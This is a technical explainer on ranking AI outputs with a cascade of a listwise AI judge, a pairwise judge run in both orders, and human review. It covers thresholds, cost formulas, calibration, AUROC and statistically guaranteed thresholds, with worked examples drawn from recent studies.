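# Confidence-gated evaluation: sending close or uncertain comparisons to pairwise judging and human review

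## How the three-stage design works

Confidence-gated evaluation ranks the outputs of AI systems when the budget is too small to compare every pair carefully. A cheap judge first grades all the candidates. If two candidates' grades are too close to rank them, or their order changes between gradings, a more expensive procedure compares the two directly. A person decides any comparison that is still unresolved.

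Rankings of this kind are common in AI development. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines the practice of having a model write several answers to one question and a judge keep the best. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), agents working in a computer terminal choose among several candidate actions at a time. Benchmark organisers rank whole systems. The problem also arises outside AI. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) group language models with job applicants, award nominees and product ideas.

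A judge is any model or person that grades or compares candidates. An AI judge is a language model that receives the task, one or more candidates and some grading instructions, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed AI judges as a substitute for human ratings, which are expensive to collect, and for rule-based programs, which work poorly on open-ended answers.

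### Three ways to ask for a grade

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one candidate per request, and the evaluator then sorts the scores. This takes n calls for n candidates, but the judge can't compare candidates directly. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of generated mobile apps, reports that the same image gets different scores on different occasions and that close candidates get the same score. Ties can remove most of the information needed to rank candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separate scores on a scale from 0 to 100 left 59.8% of pairs tied.

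Listwise grading sends all the candidates to the judge in one call and gets back a ranking, or a score for each. Its weakness is that a ranking looks the same whether the judge compared the candidates or guessed. *Looks Right, Works Right* guards against this by adding the original design, unlabelled, to the list of imitations and discarding any ranking that doesn't put it first. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate these rankings are.

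In pairwise grading, a judge picks the better of two candidates. Comparing every pair among n candidates takes n(n−1)/2 calls. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for building AI judges, does this and then ranks the outputs by win rate. Pairwise judges can also show position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls.

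| Format | The judge sees | The judge returns | Calls for n candidates | Calls for 8 | Answers read for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one candidate | a score | n | 8 | 8 |
| Listwise | all candidates | a ranking or a score for each | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Pairwise, one order | two candidates | a winner or a tie | n(n−1)/2 | 28 | 56 |
| Pairwise, both orders | two candidates, twice | two verdicts | n(n−1) | 56 | 112 |

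### From the list to the person

The first stage is a listwise pass, or preferably several passes with the candidates in shuffled order. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran one listwise prompt over three, five or seven orderings of the same answers and merged the results. A candidate's merged score is based 50% on its average score, 25% on its average rank, 20% on how often it ranked first, and 5% on a flag for well-placed caution. The benefit came from the shuffling, since repeating the same order several times gave little or no comparable benefit.

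The evaluator then needs a number for each comparison to decide whether to keep the list's order. The simplest is the margin, the gap between the two candidates' scores. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the AI judge's preference matched the human one in 46.7% of cases when its scores differed by less than 2 points, which is no better than chance. When the scores differed by 10 points or more, the preferences matched in 87.0% of cases.

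Some judges instead supply a confidence, a number that should rise with the verdict's chance of being right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a hosted model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. They used the largest probability as its confidence. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses a committee of small programs instead of a language model at this point. The committee votes on every pair, and a pair counts as uncertain if the vote is split or an estimated probability is near 0.5.

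*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) distinguishes the variance of the score difference between two candidates from the probability that their true order is the reverse of the estimated one. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, and another has a gap of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2. The first pair has the higher variance (25 versus 4), but if the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a reversed order is about 2% for the first pair and 31% for the second. The probability of reversal is therefore the better criterion for escalation, because variance would prioritise the first pair.

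Some uncertain comparisons aren't worth paying to resolve. If only the winner counts, the order of sixth and seventh place doesn't matter. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) accounts for this when allocating its judging budget. It scores each judgment by multiplying its uncertainty by the candidate's closeness to the selection boundary, then dividing by the expected cost. The score is zero if the judgment can't change the decision.

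The threshold is the margin or confidence below which a comparison moves on to the next judge. Coverage is the share of comparisons the current stage settles, and the escalation rate is the share it passes on. This kind of arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheap first stage judges every comparison and a more expensive fallback judges only the escalated ones. Whether a cascade is worthwhile depends on how much each judge costs and how many errors the fallback corrects.

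A confidence signal can be assessed by its calibration or its AUROC. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so nine in ten of the verdicts given at 0.9 should be right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. A judge that reports 0.9 every time and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts. A judge that reports 0.99 on every correct verdict and 0.98 on every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two numbers catches every error. AUROC therefore matters more for escalation, while calibration matters when choosing a threshold without labelled cases to test it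 on.

Pairs below the threshold go to a head-to-head comparison in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, the pair is settled. If they disagree, that is a reason to ask a person. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random, while the survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, describes the older convention of recording a tie.

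The JEV study used a softer version of the same test, averaging the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first, and gives B a probability of 0.85 when B comes first. A's average is (0.95 + 0.15)/2, or 0.55. Both verdicts were confident, but they contradict each other, so the average falls below a threshold of 0.9 and the pair goes to the next stage.

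The human reviewer may be a crowd worker or a specialist. *Sorting from Crowdsourced Comparisons using Expert Verifications* (2023), a theoretical paper, assumes an expert who is always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. Low confidence needn't be the only reason to ask for human review. For agents carrying out tasks, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, adds irreversible actions and costs above a set limit.

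Merging the verdicts takes two steps. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) treats a list as a set of implied pairwise results, so a ranking of eight candidates yields 28 of them. A standard model can then combine all the results into one order. The Bradley-Terry model, which *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) uses to rank scientific papers, gives each candidate i a strength s(i) and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))). Fitting the strengths to the observed results produces the ranking.

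Cheap results implied by list rankings can outvote more careful head-to-head verdicts. If three of four list passes put A above B and both head-to-head verdicts favour B, simple pooling ties the pair at three all, even though the evaluator paid for the head-to-head comparisons to settle it. The evaluator has to give the later verdicts more weight or let them override the list. *AURA* (2026), a method for auditing AI judges, treats human labels as hard constraints and keeps cases still waiting for review in a separate pool.

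Overriding a list with separate verdicts can create a circular triad, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single list can't contain one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure consistency as 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of circular triads in a full set of pairwise results and Tmax is the largest number possible, which is 20 for eight candidates. The more triads there are, the more the final order depends on how the merging rule breaks them.

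### Eight candidates, worked through

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank eight answers, A to H. Four shuffled listwise passes give average scores of 88, 87, 80, 72, 71, 60, 52 and 41, and the evaluator has set the threshold at a margin of 3 points. Only two pairs, A–B and D–E, differ by less than that. The evaluator accepts the listwise order for the other 26 of the 28 pairs, a coverage of 93%.

Both close pairs go to the pairwise judge in both orders. It picks B over A each time, so B moves to the top. With D and E it picks whichever answer comes first, which is position bias, so a person reads those two and prefers D. The final order is B, A, C, D, E, F, G, H.

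Judging all 28 pairs in both orders would have taken 56 calls. The three-stage design took eight, four for the lists and four for the two pairs, which is a sevenfold reduction. The judge's reading falls by less, because each listwise call contains eight answers and each pairwise call contains two. The judge reads 40 answers, 32 in the lists and 8 in the pairwise calls, instead of 112, or 2.8 times fewer.

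The saving in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, falls between the two figures because each call also repeats the question and the grading instructions. If those are as long as one answer, the input is 48 answer-lengths against 168, a 3.5-fold difference. Output can reduce the saving, because the listwise prompt of Huang and colleagues asks for five items on every candidate, including a written reason, while a pairwise verdict can be a single token.

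The one human judgment may still cost more than everything else. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), 105 pairwise calls over 15 items cost $0.47 in total and one listwise call over the same items cost $0.02, both less than the cost of a few minutes of a specialist's time.

### Three reasons to escalate

The two close pairs in the example look alike in the list because both have a margin of one point. A margin can be small because the candidates are nearly equal, because the judge is unsure, or because the judge's repeated judgments vary and averaging hides the variation. Each cause can occur without the others, and each calls for a different response.

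*GAUGE* (2026) includes a case where the candidates really are close. Four AI judges ranked a pool of AI agents, and all four got the overall order roughly right, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 against a reference (1 would be the identical order). On the top 11 agents alone, the correlations dropped to between 0.25 and 0.51, and none were statistically significant. The two strongest judges did no better than the others. This suggests that the top agents are too similar for even the reference to separate, so escalating to a better judge would help very little and the result should be reported as a tie.

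JEV's results on JudgeBench are quite different. Each JudgeBench pair has one objectively correct answer, so JEV's uncertainty there comes from its own limits rather than from the answers being equally good. Its confidence averaged 0.80, and 65% of the pairs fell below a threshold of 0.9. Judging alone, JEV chose correctly on 78.6% of the pairs, while GPT-6, a stronger and far more expensive judge, chose correctly on 93.1%, so a better judge removes much of the uncertainty.

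Judges can also contradict themselves while reporting high confidence. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models compare passages for their relevance to a search query, in both orders. On about 75% of the tied pairs, the model reversed its preference when the order changed and was more than 95% confident both times. A gate based on the confidence of a single call would accept all of these judgments. *SCOPE* (2026), which builds a pairwise judge that abstains when unsure, gives the same warning about position bias.

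Swapping the order of the candidates can expose unstable verdicts that repeating the same request misses. Li and colleagues sent JEV 96 repeat requests and saw no verdict change, but reversing the candidates changed 3.7% of its verdicts on RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly ordinary preferences, and 11.1% on JudgeBench.

A judge can also be wrong without any of these signs. On free-text answers with no reference to check against, JEV agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time at an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, about chance, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

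### Whether anyone has tested the whole design

No published study appears to have run all three stages together, using confidence to decide what passes from the list to the pairwise judge and then to a person. The closest example is a competition for AI systems that make teaching videos, described in *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An AI judge scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams, and the ten best systems went to a crowd of 59 people, who made 246 pairwise comparisons. A panel of teachers, principals and professors then ranked the three finalists.

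The competition ran its stages in the same order as this design, but it advanced systems by rank rather than by confidence. The top ten went through, however small the gap between tenth and eleventh. It also differed in using people for both the pairwise judging and the final ranking. The competition still shows why a later stage is useful. The AI judge clearly identified the weak systems, but it gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores, in an order that didn't match people's preferences.

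Other work covers at most two of the stages. *LLM-as-an-Improver* has the judge assess everything once, spends the remaining budget where it could change the ranking, and compares the top two in both orders, all without human review. *Codifying the Judge* compares pairs with lightweight programs and sends uncertain ones to an AI judge, but never grades a list. Goldberger and Rudi move from ratings to comparisons, using human evaluators throughout. The method in *PEAR* (2026) is called a "confidence-gated verifier ladder", which sounds similar, but its rungs are tests of an industrial search system, from replayed data up to live users.

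The evidence therefore covers the parts of the design separately, and those results can't simply be multiplied to get a result for the whole. The pairs that reach a person are the ones on which the earlier judges failed, and people may find them hard too. In *ReFigBench*, independent annotators agreed on 59.1% of the pairs that more than one of them judged, even though those pairs weren't chosen for being close.

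## When escalating is worth its cost

Let c1 be the average cost of a first-stage verdict, c2 the average cost of a fallback verdict, and e the escalation rate. A two-stage cascade runs the first stage on every comparison and the fallback on a share e of them, so its average cost per comparison is c1 + e·c2. Sending every comparison straight to the fallback costs c2 per comparison, so the cascade is cheaper whenever e is below 1 − c1/c2.

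A cascade with a very cheap first stage easily meets this condition. Li and colleagues measured fees of $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for JEV and $12.182 for GPT-6, so a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 saves money unless it escalates more than 99.6% of its comparisons. The fees for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much closer, at $4.193 and $6.087, so a cascade from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol would lose money if it escalated more than 31%. The first-stage cost, c1, has to include every call, so judging each pair in both orders doubles it.

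The formula also assumes that escalated comparisons cost no more than average to judge with the fallback, but hard comparisons often cost more. When Li and colleagues escalated 31.5% of 1,610 pairs, the cascade cost 41.4% of what GPT-6 alone would have cost, while the formula predicts about 32%. A disproportionate number of the escalated pairs came from JudgeBench, and the reported fees imply that judging a JudgeBench pair with GPT-6 cost nearly three times as much as judging a RewardBench pair.

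Adding a human stage raises the average cost to c1 + e1·c2 + e1·e2·c3, where e1 is the share of comparisons the first stage escalates, e2 is the share of those that the fallback passes on, and c3 is the cost of a human verdict. Suppose a review costs $1, e1 is 30% and e2 is 10%. At the JEV and GPT-6 fees, 1,000 comparisons would then cost $0.04 for JEV, $3.65 for GPT-6 and $30 for the 30 human reviews. Human review would make up 89% of the total cost, though only 3% of the comparisons would reach it.

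By the same algebra, using an AI judge before human review saves money if e2 is below 1 − c2/c3. That threshold is 98.8% here, so GPT-6 covers its fee by settling 1.2% of the comparisons it receives. Its mistakes on the comparisons it settles are likely to cost far more than its fee.

### Where a cascade's accuracy comes from

A cascade and its fallback return the same verdict on every escalated comparison, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the comparisons the first stage keeps. This gives an identity:

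accuracy of cascade = accuracy of fallback + K1 − K2

K1 is the share of all comparisons that the first stage keeps and that only it judges correctly. K2 is the share that the first stage keeps but that only the fallback would have judged correctly. The fallback's accuracy on escalated comparisons cancels out.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) illustrates this with 352 verdicts on chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a set of replies with human ratings. JEV was the first stage and Gemini 3.8 Flash the fallback. The verdicts were ratings on a scale with several levels, so confidence could fall below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.30, the cascade kept 301 of JEV's verdicts and escalated the other 51 to Gemini. Among the 301, only JEV was right on 27 and only Gemini on 32, which put the cascade 5 verdicts, or 1.4 points, below Gemini alone. Among the 51, only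 Gemini was right on 16 and only JEV on 1, so escalation put the cascade 4.3 points above JEV alone. Escalation did not narrow the gap with Gemini, because the cascade used Gemini's own verdicts on those 51.

Raising the threshold to 0.50 cut the number of kept verdicts to 193. Among these, JEV alone was right on 14 and Gemini alone was right on 12. At that threshold, the cascade finished 0.6 points ahead of Gemini. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

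A cascade can't fix an error that both judges make, because the first judge's wrong verdict either stands or is replaced by the fallback's wrong verdict. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24, and both were wrong on 15 pairs. Even a perfect gate, which always picked whichever judge was right, would reach only 95.7% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 alone. AI judges often share errors, so a cascade is usually more useful for reducing cost than for improving accuracy.

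### Comparing with random escalation

Sending comparisons to a better judge tends to raise accuracy, even if they are chosen at random. So to show that the confidence signal is useful, an evaluator needs a random-escalation control, which is a second cascade that escalates the same number of comparisons, or spends the same amount, but picks them at random.

Suppose the first stage is right on 80% of comparisons and the fallback on 90%. Escalating a random 30% gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 90%, or 83%. Now suppose a confidence gate picks the 30% to escalate, and on those comparisons the first stage would be right 50% of the time and the fallback 80%. Escalating them raises accuracy by 0.3 × (80% − 50%), or 9 points, to 89%. Random escalation would have added 3 points, so choosing comparisons by confidence adds the other 6.

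*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives this as a formula. The cascade's error rate equals that of random escalation, plus the covariance between escalation and the fallback's errors, minus the covariance between escalation and the first stage's errors. In the example, the covariances are 0.03 and 0.09, which gives the same 6 points. A good gate escalates comparisons that the first stage gets wrong and the fallback gets right.

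If escalated comparisons are unusually expensive, a random-escalation control should match the cascade's spending, because escalating the same number of random comparisons would cost less. Li and colleagues matched spending in dollars. Across 4,850 judgments, their cascade scored 90.2% at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 89.0% for random escalation and 90.0% for GPT-6 alone.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) gives a formula for the gain over random escalation in a two-stage cascade. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain is the first stage's value of a(1 − a)(AUROC − 0.5) minus the fallback's. Here a is the accuracy of the judge in question, and AUROC measures how well the *first stage's* confidence separates that judge's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, even when the judge is the fallback.

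Suppose the accuracies are again 80% and 90%, and the first stage's confidence predicts whether its own verdicts are correct with an AUROC of 0.80 and whether the fallback's are correct with an AUROC of 0.70. The terms are then 0.048 and 0.018, so the average gain is 3.0 points. If the second AUROC rises to 0.80, the gain falls to 2.1 points, even though the confidence detects the first stage's mistakes just as well. The confidence now better reflects how hard a comparison is for both judges, so the gate sends on more comparisons that the fallback also gets wrong. An evaluator who reports only the first AUROC can't tell these two cases apart.

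### Setting the threshold from costs

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimal rule for a classifier that can decline to answer. In terms of costs, the classifier should decline when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. Suppose a judge's confidence q is its true chance of being right, an error costs L, and a review costs R. The judge should then escalate when (1 − q)L > R, or equivalently when q < 1 − R/L. If an error costs $10 and a review costs $1, it should escalate when its confidence is below 0.90.

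This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability r, escalation costs R + rL on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − r − R/L. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the general version for two models in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They show that it is best to escalate when the fallback's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of calling the fallback divided by the cost of an error.

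If the reviewer errs on 5% of such comparisons, the threshold in the example drops to 0.85. At a confidence of 0.75, keeping the verdict has an expected cost of $2.50, while a review costs $1 plus an expected $0.50 for reviewer error, so escalating saves $1. If the reviewer errs on 30%, the threshold drops to 0.60. The same review is then expected to cost $4, so the evaluator should keep the AI judge's verdict.

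| Cost of an error | Reviewer never errs | Reviewer errs on 5% | Reviewer errs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | never escalate |
| $10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| $100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

*Confidence below which a $1 review is worthwhile, for a choice between two candidates.*

The relevant error rate is the reviewer's rate on the comparisons that reach review, which may be well above their usual rate. A rate of 30% is plausible. Two reviewers who each err independently on 30% of two-way choices would agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²), about as often as the annotators of *ReFigBench* did.

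These thresholds also assume that the judge's confidence is well calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. An evaluator with labelled comparisons can instead fit the threshold to them, and some methods for doing this provide a statistical guarantee.

One kind of error may do more harm than the other. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalises the principle to any table of costs by calculating the expected cost of each action and choosing the lowest. It can then be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a card payment gains 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. If the bank refuses the payment, it loses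 $20 if the payment is legitimate and gains $20 if it is fraudulent. With a 5% chance of fraud, approving a $2,000 payment loses $62 on average and refusing it loses $18, so the bank should refuse it even though it is probably legitimate. The bank should approve a $100 payment with the same chance of fraud, because approving it loses only $3.10 on average.

A choice between an old system and a new one can work the same way. If wrongly releasing the new system costs $90 and wrongly keeping the old one costs $10, the new system should be released only if it has at least a 90% chance of being better. A rule that treats both errors equally and releases whichever system looks better would release the new one too readily, even with accurate confidence estimates.

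### When errors cost more than judging

At $10 per error, saving on AI fees rarely makes sense. Suppose a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 escalates 30% of comparisons. By the simple formula, it saves $8.48 per 1,000 comparisons, less than the cost of one extra error, so it is worth using only if its accuracy stays within 0.085 percentage points of GPT-6's. If an error costs $0.10, the same saving pays for about 85 extra errors, or 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

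Zellinger and Thomson found a similar crossover on hard mathematics questions. They tuned three cascades on 250 questions and tested them on another 250, all with Qwen3 235B as the fallback. With no charge for delay, Qwen3 alone generally did better than the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. The crossover rose to $10 when delay was priced at $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 when it was priced at $10 a minute.

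The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first stage was the exception among the three. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios, including some with errors priced at $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was worse at solving problems than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but better at detecting its own mistakes. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the dollar figures are dated, but the comparison still shows why the most accurate cheap judge isn't always the best first stage.

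When a human review costs $1, careful gating matters even if an error costs $10. For the three-stage design, this suggests that when errors are expensive, the gate between AI judges can escalate almost everything the stronger judge is more likely to get right, but the gate before human review should be much stricter.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

Low confidence identifies comparisons that the first stage may have got wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fallback would do better or whether the answer matters.

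Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence alone is enough to decide which cases to escalate if it ranks them in the same order as the fallback's advantage does. This holds, for example, if the fallback is equally reliable on every case. It can fail if the fallback is a specialist, since the gate may send it cases outside its specialty, where it is worse than the first stage. It can also fail if some labels are random, because neither model can beat chance on those cases and escalating them doesn't improve accuracy. Human preference data may contain similar cases, where two answers are so evenly matched that the recorded winner depends on who judged them.

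One remedy is to train the gate to directly predict how much the fallback would improve on the first model. Bouchard compared this kind of gate with one that predicts whether the first model is correct, giving both the same numerical representation of the question and answer. Predicting the improvement gave two-model cascades larger gains on four of five benchmarks. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the gain over the best single model within budget rose from 4.65 to 7.32 points.

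Stakes need to be considered separately because the cost of an error can differ from pair to pair. If an evaluator only wants a good answer to use, misordering two nearly equal candidates costs almost nothing. Suppose quality is worth $1 a point and two answers differ by half a point. Choosing between them by coin toss loses $0.25 on average, which doesn't justify a $1 review.

Two equally uncertain pairs can also have very different stakes. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimated gap of 1 point with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each estimated order has a 46% chance of being wrong. Trusting that order loses about 0.35 points on average for the first pair and 3.5 for the second. This average loss is called the expected opportunity cost in research on selecting the top candidates.

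That reasoning changes if a prize, a release or a cutoff depends on the order. Suppose candidates D and E, fourth and fifth in the earlier list of eight, are competing for the last of four funded places. The loser gets nothing even if the gap in quality is tiny, so a smaller gap no longer makes an error less harmful. Reviewing a near-tie may then be worthwhile, provided the reviewer can tell the candidates apart. If the reviewer can't, the evaluator might do better to split the prize or fund a fifth place.

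### How many stages to use

An evaluator with more than one gate has to divide the budget between them. Bouchard proves that at the best set of thresholds, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected further cost is the same at every gate. Each gate's ratio covers only the comparisons right at its threshold, since a small change in the threshold would affect only those.

Suppose that escalating such a comparison at the first gate raises its chance of a correct verdict by 10 percentage points. The call costs $0.02 and has a 20% chance of leading to a $1 review, so the expected cost is $0.22 and the gain is 0.45 additional correct verdicts per dollar. At the second gate, which sends comparisons to a person, a $1 review raises the chance by 20 points, a gain of 0.20 per dollar. The evaluator should escalate more at the first gate and less at the second until the gains per dollar are equal.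 Bouchard's search, which is based on this condition, came within 0.12 percentage points of an exhaustive search's accuracy on new questions in all 20 comparisons between the two searches.

Bouchard also tested whether extra stages help, using eight language models, five benchmarks and nine scores for deciding when to escalate. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard selected the models and thresholds that performed best on half the questions and measured their accuracy on the other half. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points.

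Overfitting explains only part of this. The search often chose longer cascades because they did better on the first half of the questions, but the advantage didn't carry over. Even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

With better confidence scores, adding a third model could help. The first-stage scores in the chosen two-model cascades had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. When Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains vanished when the simulated scores, still with an AUROC of 0.9, also reflected how hard each question was for the other models.

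Every stage in these experiments was a language model, so the results don't rule out that a human third stage would help. A person could add more than a third model did, but only by correctly judging comparisons that both AI judges get wrong. The second judge would also need to have low confidence on those comparisons, so that they get sent to the person.

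## Thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee

Chow's rule sets a threshold from costs, but it needs well-calibrated confidence. An evaluator who doubts the calibration can collect human verdicts on a sample of comparisons, called the calibration set, and look for a threshold above which the judge and the humans rarely disagree. That threshold may look safe only because of chance in the sample. Several methods now account for this and come with a proven statistical guarantee.

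Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, brought this approach to AI judges. The evaluator chooses two numbers. One is α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with humans among the verdicts the judge keeps. The other is δ, the acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold. The aim is a threshold λ for which

P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

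with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. If α and δ are both 0.10, and the evaluator repeated the procedure with many fresh calibration sets, at most one in ten would produce a threshold with more than 10% disagreement. Where several people labelled a pair, "human" means the majority. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but a small one may leave the judge with no verdicts to keep.

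### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

Suppose the judge keeps n calibration pairs at some threshold and disagrees with the humans on k of them. The evaluator's upper bound on the true disagreement rate is the highest rate at which k or fewer disagreements would have a probability of at least δ. With δ at 0.10, 5 disagreements in 100 pairs give a bound of 9.1%, and 6 give 10.3%. Even with no disagreements, the judge has to keep 22 pairs before the bound drops below 10%, 45 pairs for 5%, and 230 for 1%.

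Testing many thresholds gives luck more chances. The standard correction makes every test stricter, which reduces coverage. Jung and colleagues avoid it by testing in a fixed order, from the highest threshold down, and stopping at the first failure. Here is an invented example with α and δ both at 0.10:

| Threshold | Pairs kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
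| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% | passes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | passes |
| 0.85 | 150 | 11 | 7.3% | 10.9% | fails |

The evaluator uses 0.90, the last threshold that passed. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests on the way down passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if disagreement doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. If the confidence measure ranks verdicts badly, the evaluator just stops earlier and keeps fewer of them.

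Jung and colleagues also tried leaving out the upper bound, which allows for luck, and choosing the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement rate was under the target. On TL;DR, a dataset of online post summaries compared by people, GPT-4-turbo with a threshold chosen this way reached a 90% agreement target in only 47.5% of runs.

### Simulated Annotators

The test accepts any confidence measure, but coverage depends on how well the measure separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found that AI judges were overconfident, whether they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen verdict or asked the judge to state a number. Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel. The evaluator takes K past choices from each of N people and prompts the judge N times, each time with one person's choices as examples. The confidence is the average probability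 of the most favoured verdict:

confidence = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | pair, examples from annotator j)

Suppose five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30. The judge picks A with a confidence of 0.68, although three of the prompts gave 0.85 or more.

With five annotators and five examples each, GPT-4-turbo's AUROC on AlpacaEval, a set of compared chatbot replies, was 0.723. It was 0.642 using the judge's own probability and 0.550 when the judge stated its confidence as a number. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from human preferences. On TL;DR, though, coin flips raised the AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real choices raised it to 0.755.

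### The cascade and its price

For a cascade, Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge only on the pairs that earlier judges escalated, and divide δ by the number of judges. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of its judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. With three judges and δ at 0.10, each test uses 0.033, which raises the minimum number of clean pairs per test from 22 to 33.

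Calibrating the pairwise threshold on escalated pairs also matters when the first stage is a listwise pass. Those pairs are closer than average, so a threshold fitted to ordinary pairs would probably be too lenient for them.

The experiments ran a cascade of Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with 500 labelled pairs for calibration on the two larger datasets. All three judges are now old, so the coverage figures are little guide to current ones, but the experiments still test the method. On TL;DR, the cascade settled 55.7% of pairs and reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of runs; the guarantee at δ = 0.10 requires at least 90% of runs. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' replies to their own questions, it settled 63.2% of pairs and reached 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4-turbo made 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4-turbo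 judged every Chatbot Arena pair alone, it agreed with the human label about 78% of the time.

The cascade's savings depend on the target. With one simulated annotator and an 80% target on Chatbot Arena, it settled 77.6% of pairs at 21.5% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-4-turbo. At an 85% target, it settled 60.9% at 65.5% of the cost, which is slightly more per settled pair than GPT-4-turbo alone. Using five simulated annotators raised coverage by 2.3 points, but the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo pass over every pair. Jung and colleagues report a saving of about 40% for this version, relative to GPT-4-turbo also running five prompts.

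The cascade abstains on pairs it can't settle, and no one reviews them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which an uncertain judge searches the web before abstaining. It marks the remaining cases for human review but doesn't conduct the review. People also seem to find such cases harder. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts per pair on Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the cascade settled, compared with 81.5% on pairs where it abstained.

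### SCOPE and Bidirectional Preference Entropy

Simulated Annotators averages over example choices but doesn't deal with position bias. *SCOPE* does, using a measure called Bidirectional Preference Entropy. It starts from the same average as the JEV study, the mean probability that A is better over the two orders. If that average is p̄, the uncertainty score is

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

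which runs from 0, for certainty, to 0.693 when p̄ is 0.5. If the judge gives A probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 in the two orders, p̄ is 0.95 and s is 0.20. The contradictory verdicts in the earlier JEV example, which averaged 0.55, would give an s of 0.69, almost the maximum.

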